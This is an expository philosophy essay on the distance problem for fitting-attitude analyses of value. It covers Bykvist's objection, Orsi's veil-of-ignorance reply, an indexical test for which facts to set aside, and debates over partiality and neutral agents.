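The fitting-attitude analysis implies that one thing is better than another if and only if it would be fitting to favour it more, if one contemplated them both. This could be false even if the good things are exactly the things it is fitting to favour. Bykvist argues that it is false when favouring consists of feelings about things we merely imagine. Such feelings had seemed the most promising kind of favouring because people can have them about egrets in a world without believers. The distance problem is that how strongly it is fitting to feel about something depends partly on one's relation to it, which does not affect its value.

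Orsi reports cases involving three kinds of distance: personal, temporal and modal (between the actual world and other possible worlds). It seems fitting for a parent to take more pleasure in her own child's enjoyment than in another child's equal enjoyment, but her child's enjoyment isn't better. It may be fitting to feel worse about a recent tragedy involving a few people than about the Punic Wars, though the wars were arguably worse. And it seems fitting to feel worse about 100 deaths that happened yesterday than about 101 that could have happened then but didn't, although the 101 deaths would arguably be worse.

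The personal version is much older than Bykvist's paper. Köglsperger (2026), in *Fitting Blame and the Partiality Problem*, traces it to Brand Blanshard, who raised it against Ewing in 1961. People feel more aversion to their own child's suffering than to a stranger's, without thinking the stranger's suffering less bad. In Blanshard's words, "the judged badness may be the same while the fitting attitudes differ."

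In his abstract, Bykvist calls the difficulty a new version of the wrong-reason objection. As with the demon's threat, a fact unrelated to how good a thing is affects how one should respond to it. A defender could say that the demon's threat doesn't make the mud *merit* anything. But it is much harder to say that a parent's special delight in her own child is unmerited, so appealing to fittingness doesn't obviously help here.

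An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose the fitting strength of a response is the value of its object multiplied by the responder's closeness to that object, measured from 0 to 1. Marta's daughter and Tom's son each spend a happy afternoon at a fair, and each afternoon has a value of 10.

| Invented example | Value | Marta's closeness | Fitting strength for Marta | Tom's closeness | Fitting strength for Tom |
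|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter's afternoon | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| The son's afternoon | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

If we judge value by Marta's fitting responses, the daughter's afternoon is better, and if we judge it by Tom's, the son's is, but neither conclusion is right. The same calculation also reverses the ranking of the deaths by badness. If closeness is 1 for actual deaths and 0.5 for merely possible ones, the fitting displeasure is 100 for the 100 actual deaths and only 50.5 for the 101 possible ones.

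Multiplication is a simple instance of an idea in Oddie's *Value, Reality and Desire*. As Orsi summarises it, the fitting response to a good depends on its magnitude and on its distance from the person contemplating it. This causes Oddie no trouble because he doesn't define goodness in terms of the response, so he can work out the fitting response from the value and the distance. A defender of the FA analysis has to work out the value from the response, and so must first remove the effect of distance.

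### Zero distance

The obvious repair is to hold distance fixed. The revised formula is:

*x* is good to degree *n* if and only if, were one to contemplate *x* from zero distance, the fitting response would be to favour it to degree *n*.

In the invented example, zero distance means a closeness of 1. Both afternoons then merit a response of 10, and the 101 deaths merit slightly more displeasure than the 100. Chemists do something similar when they give boiling points at a standard pressure, because water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Chemists can say what that standard pressure is, but Bykvist considers two accounts of what zero distance might be and rejects both.

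On one account, a person is at zero distance from a state when she imagines it as actual, as present and, if it concerns someone else, as happening to herself. This works fairly well for a toothache but fails for states spread over several times or several people. Suppose a lifeguard exhausts himself pulling a swimmer out of the sea. Someone who imagines being either one is still at some distance from the other. She could take up each perspective in turn, but she would then need another standpoint from which to respond to the whole, and Bykvist regards such a "view from nowhere" as impossible.

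A defender might try adding up the responses from each perspective. That would make the value of the whole the sum of the values of what happens to each person, which is a controversial view. For example, an unequal distribution of a benefit may be worse than an equal one with the same total, even though the inequality isn't something that happens to any one person.

The other account uses a veil of ignorance, a device John Rawls made famous in his theory of justice. A person behind the veil doesn't know who she is, what time it is or which possible world is actual. Marta would not know which child was hers, so it would be fitting for her to favour the two afternoons equally. Bykvist has two complaints about this account.

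His first objection concerns solitary goods, which anyone contemplating them can tell are not actual. Take the state of there being *unhappy* egrets but no past, present or future contemplators. Anyone who contemplates this state knows that it doesn't obtain in her world, because she is contemplating it. No veil can hide this from her, so nobody can be at zero distance from the state. The revised formula therefore depends on what would be fitting if something impossible were the case. On the usual logic of such conditionals, any claim about what would be so if something impossible happened is true, because there is no possible case in which it fails. So it is true that it would be fitting to favour this state, and the formula counts the egrets' misery as good and, by the same reasoning, as good to every degree at once.

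One of Orsi's referees suggested that a conditional of this kind might have no truth-value. That would avoid the absurd result but wouldn't rescue the definition. If the conditional is neither true nor false, the definition implies that the same holds for any claim about how good or bad the egrets' misery is, yet their misery is surely bad.

Bykvist's second complaint is that imagining something is a kind of distance. Someone who knowingly imagines that there are happy gnomes still disbelieves in them. Bykvist thinks it would be fitting to take more pleasure in happy gnomes if one believed that they existed than if one merely imagined them as actual. Yet happy gnomes seem equally good either way, so the response that is fitting behind the veil is too weak.

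This second complaint does less damage to claims about which of two states is better than to claims about how good each one is. If imagining weakened every fitting response by the same proportion, the better of two imagined states would still merit the stronger response. The defender could then use the strength of imaginative feeling as the scale, much as one can measure a room in yards rather than metres. But it is not obvious that imagining weakens all fitting responses equally. It may weaken terror and pleasure by different proportions.

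### Making facts count for nothing

Orsi accepts the objection to imagining oneself in the other person's place, but defends the veil. He points out that a person can ignore a fact either by somehow forgetting it or by not treating it as relevant, as a judge ignores evidence she has ruled inadmissible. Bykvist's first complaint assumes that we must forget the facts, but on Orsi's account we need only "do as if they didn't count". He thinks Rawls meant his own veil the same way, since people who use it to think about justice don't really forget their income or social position.

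Someone who contemplates the egrets can't help knowing that they aren't actual, but she can set this aside. Orsi compares two states. In one there are many happy egrets and no believers. In the other there are just as many happy egrets and a few unhappy ones, and nothing rules out believers. If we set aside the facts about actuality, it is fitting to take more pleasure in the first state, which makes it better. If we consider those facts, it may be fitting to favour the second, since it could be actual and someone might even bring it about. In the same way, a person can be at zero distance from the unhappy egrets, and then it is fitting to disfavour them. The conditional is no longer about something impossible, so their misery is bad on this analysis.

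He deals with the gnomes by extending the veil to cover whether one believes that a state obtains, since this is another relation one can have to the state. Happy gnomes then merit the same response whether one believes in them or only imagines them.

A referee raised a further objection. Suppose 100 people will be happy tomorrow, and 100 people could have been just as happy a century ago but weren't. If distance makes it fitting to favour tomorrow's happiness more, it seems to follow that favouring the two equally isn't fitting, but surely it is. Orsi answers that both responses are fitting to some extent. Equal favour is fitting because anyone can set the difference in distance aside. Favouring tomorrow's happiness more is also fitting, given the actual distances, and may be more fitting overall. Even then, equal favour remains fitting to some extent, and this is what makes the two states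 equally good.

This is a good reply to the complaint about impossibility, but the revised formula needs careful reading. A man at his brother's funeral might manage to treat their kinship as irrelevant and feel only mild regret. If kinship affects what is fitting, ignoring it doesn't make mild regret the fitting response, because the dead man is still his brother. So the veil has to exclude the facts themselves, not just people's thoughts about them, so that the value of a state corresponds to the response that the *remaining* facts would make fitting. Orsi's talk of silencing the relevance of certain facts suggests that he has something like this in mind.

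Bykvist replied to Orsi in *Mind* in 2015 and reconsidered the analysis in *'They Smiled at the Good and Frowned at the Bad'* (2023).

### Can a defender list the facts without mentioning value?

Orsi's list of facts to set aside includes personal, temporal and modal relations, and also belief, which he adds because of the gnomes. He admits that more work is needed on what belongs on the list. A critic will suspect that the real rule is "set aside whatever affects the fitting response without affecting the value". That rule would always give the right answers, but it would make the definition circular.

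Achs and Na'aman show how long the list may have to be. A mild quip is still amusing after a month, but it is no longer fitting for someone who has laughed at it all month to keep laughing. A wrongdoer can be blameworthy even if it isn't fitting for someone who regularly does the same thing to blame her. They conclude that if something is regrettable or amusing, the matching response is fitting for somebody, at some time and to some degree, but that this doesn't settle who should respond, when or how strongly. Fitting-attitude analyses therefore face their own wrong-kind problem, because some facts that bear on fit don't belong in an analysis of value.

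Achs and Na'aman also suggest a possible solution, which is that perhaps only the facts that make a response fitting bear on value, and not the enablers. The harm an invasion will cause makes it fitting to fear it, whereas the fact that it hasn't happened yet is only an enabler. But they admit that this doesn't tell us how to sort the facts, and the distinction is especially hard to apply to the strength of a response. The fact that the child is Marta's seems to increase the delight that is fitting for her, rather than just allow the child's enjoyment to have its usual effect.

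A better test may be whether stating the fact requires a word like "I" or "now". What these indexical words refer to depends on who uses them and when. Anyone describing the two afternoons can say that one child is Marta's, but only Marta can add "and I am Marta". Howard quotes several philosophers who explain impartiality this way, including Kieran Setiya, who holds that agent-neutral value depends on descriptions of consequences that "make no indexical reference to you".

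This test covers every item on Orsi's list without mentioning value. Time enters through "now" and belief through "I believe". David Lewis argued that "actual" is indexical too, since each speaker uses it for the world she is in. Relationships can still matter when they are part of the state itself. If betrayal by a friend is worse than betrayal by a stranger, the description keeps the friendship and omits only that the friend was *mine*.

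So the list needn't make the definition circular. A critic can still ask why the response that is fitting without indexical facts should define goodness, since goodness isn't a convention like the chemists' choice of standard pressure. As Orsi notes, Oddie's theory gives no special status to any one position, while the revised formula has to. The defender's best answer is probably that plain goodness is the kind of value that doesn't vary with who is asking, so its definition should leave out whatever does. We use our understanding of goodness to choose the definition, just as we use our understanding of any term to define it, but the word "good" doesn't appear in the definition.

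### Strength of feeling, or preference?

Even once distance is dealt with, a thing may not merit one particular strength of feeling. Achs and Na'aman imagine an American and an Englishman with identical tastes, each eating the best meal of his life. They think greater delight would plausibly be fitting for the American because of the difference in culture. The veil could set nationality aside, but they also cite Barry Maguire's example of unexpectedly light rush-hour traffic in Los Angeles, which makes it fitting to be more than mildly pleased but less than ecstatic. Any feeling within that range is fitting, so "to degree *n*" requires more precision than fittingness provides.

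Ranges also make comparisons difficult because they can overlap. If one thing merits a feeling of strength 4 to 6 and a slightly better thing merits one of 5 to 7, a person could feel 6 about the worse thing and 5 about the better one, and each feeling would be fitting on its own.

Andersson and Green Werkmäster (2019) discuss where in the analysis degrees of value could come from. Most FA theorists don't think the normative part, such as fittingness, comes in degrees, so they have to put the degrees in the attitude. Another option is to put them in both, so that a very valuable thing is one it is *very fitting* to like *very much*. A third is to put them in the normative part alone. This would avoid the distance problem if Marta could say that it is just as fitting to be pleased about Tom's son as about her daughter, though not as strongly. The third option is attractive for buck-passers,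 because reasons have weights, but Marta also seems to have *weightier* reasons to be pleased about her own child, so distance would affect the weights as well.

Brentano's appeal to correct preference, rather than strength of feeling, solves the problem of overlapping ranges. It doesn't solve the distance problem, because closeness also affects which preferences are fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a friend and a stranger are both drowning and only one can be saved. The two rescues would be equally good, yet it seems fitting to prefer that one's friend survives.

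### Friends, strangers and neutral agents

Cases like this are the subject of a wider dispute about partiality. Köglsperger sets it out as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Two things can be equally valuable.
2. Two things are equally valuable if and only if it is fitting for everyone to value them equally.
3. It is sometimes fitting for certain people to value equally valuable things unequally, because of personal relationships.

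Jonas Olson rejects the third claim. He holds that friendship gives me a reason to prefer my friend's rescue but doesn't make the preference fitting, so partiality is a case of the wrong kind of reason. The encyclopedia entry objects that, unlike the demon's threat, friendship does seem to make the preference merited. Achs and Na'aman offer a useful test. Facts that bear on fit can change an attitude directly, as when someone stops being proud of a famous general on learning that she isn't descended from him, while facts about an attitude's usefulness can only lead us to try to manage it. By this test friendship bears on fit, since a person who recognises her friend in the water doesn't have to get herself to prefer his rescue.

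Michael Smith's view challenges the second claim by making betterness relative to the person, so that my friend's rescue is better relative to me. Köglsperger proposes something similar for blame. Strong indignation is fitting for Anne if a stranger insults her husband, but only mild indignation is fitting if she hears of an identical insult to someone she doesn't know. Köglsperger therefore distinguishes agent-relative from agent-neutral blameworthiness. A similar distinction for goodness would account for Marta's and Tom's different responses. But the defender would still need to analyse agent-neutral goodness, which is what most philosophers take plain goodness to be.

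McHugh and Way (2021), in *Value and Idiosyncratic Fitting Attitudes*, note that buck-passers already have a solution to the problem of partiality, and offer what they consider an equally attractive one in terms of fittingness. As Howard explains it, a preference is idiosyncratically fitting if it is fitting for one person but not for everyone. A neutral agent is someone for whom no preference between the two things is idiosyncratically fitting, and the better thing is the one it is fitting for a neutral agent to prefer. This account identifies partiality by how fitting preferences are distributed among people, so it doesn't need a list of facts to set aside.

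Howard objects that a bias doesn't become impartial when everyone shares it. In his example, the only people in the universe are Sam, Sarah and Steven. All three are friends of Sarah's, and it is fitting for all of them to prefer that she, rather than Steven, escapes danger. Nobody's preference is idiosyncratic, so her escape wrongly counts as better. Requiring the preference to be fitting for all *possible* agents doesn't help if Sarah is so charismatic that no one could fail to be her friend.

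Bykvist's egrets are a less fanciful case than Steven, who oddly prefers Sarah's escape to his own, or a universally irresistible friend, who is hard to imagine. The comparison is between there being at least one thinking creature and there being happy egrets but no thinking creatures, ever. Everyone who can make this comparison lives in a world where the first state obtains and the second doesn't. If it is fitting to care more about what is actual, then *every* possible thinker has a fitting bias towards the first state. McHugh and Way's test can't detect this bias because it isn't idiosyncratic, but Orsi's veil can, because it sets actuality aside whether or not everyone is affected in the same way.

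Howard reports that McHugh and Way have also appealed to indexical facts, holding that Sam's preference is fitting because Sarah is "my friend", as Sam would put it. Howard replies that this is a feature of Sam's thought rather than of Sarah. On McHugh and Way's theory, an attitude is fitting when it gets its object right, and whether it does so generally doesn't depend on the perspective of the person who has it. He concludes that they need two kinds of fittingness, one for what is impartially good and another for the people closest to us, and that their theory would then lose much of its simplicity.

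We may need only one kind of fittingness, a relation between an attitude, its object and the position of the person who has the attitude. Similarly, a distant tower takes up less of a photograph than a nearby shed, though both parts of the photograph are accurate. The camera's position explains this without a second kind of accuracy. But the comparison raises a problem for a defender of the FA analysis. We explain the tower's size in the photograph by its height and its distance from the camera, and nobody would define its height as its size in a photograph taken from some special spot. If fitting responses vary with distance in the same way, it is natural to think, as Oddie does, that value is prior to fitting responses.
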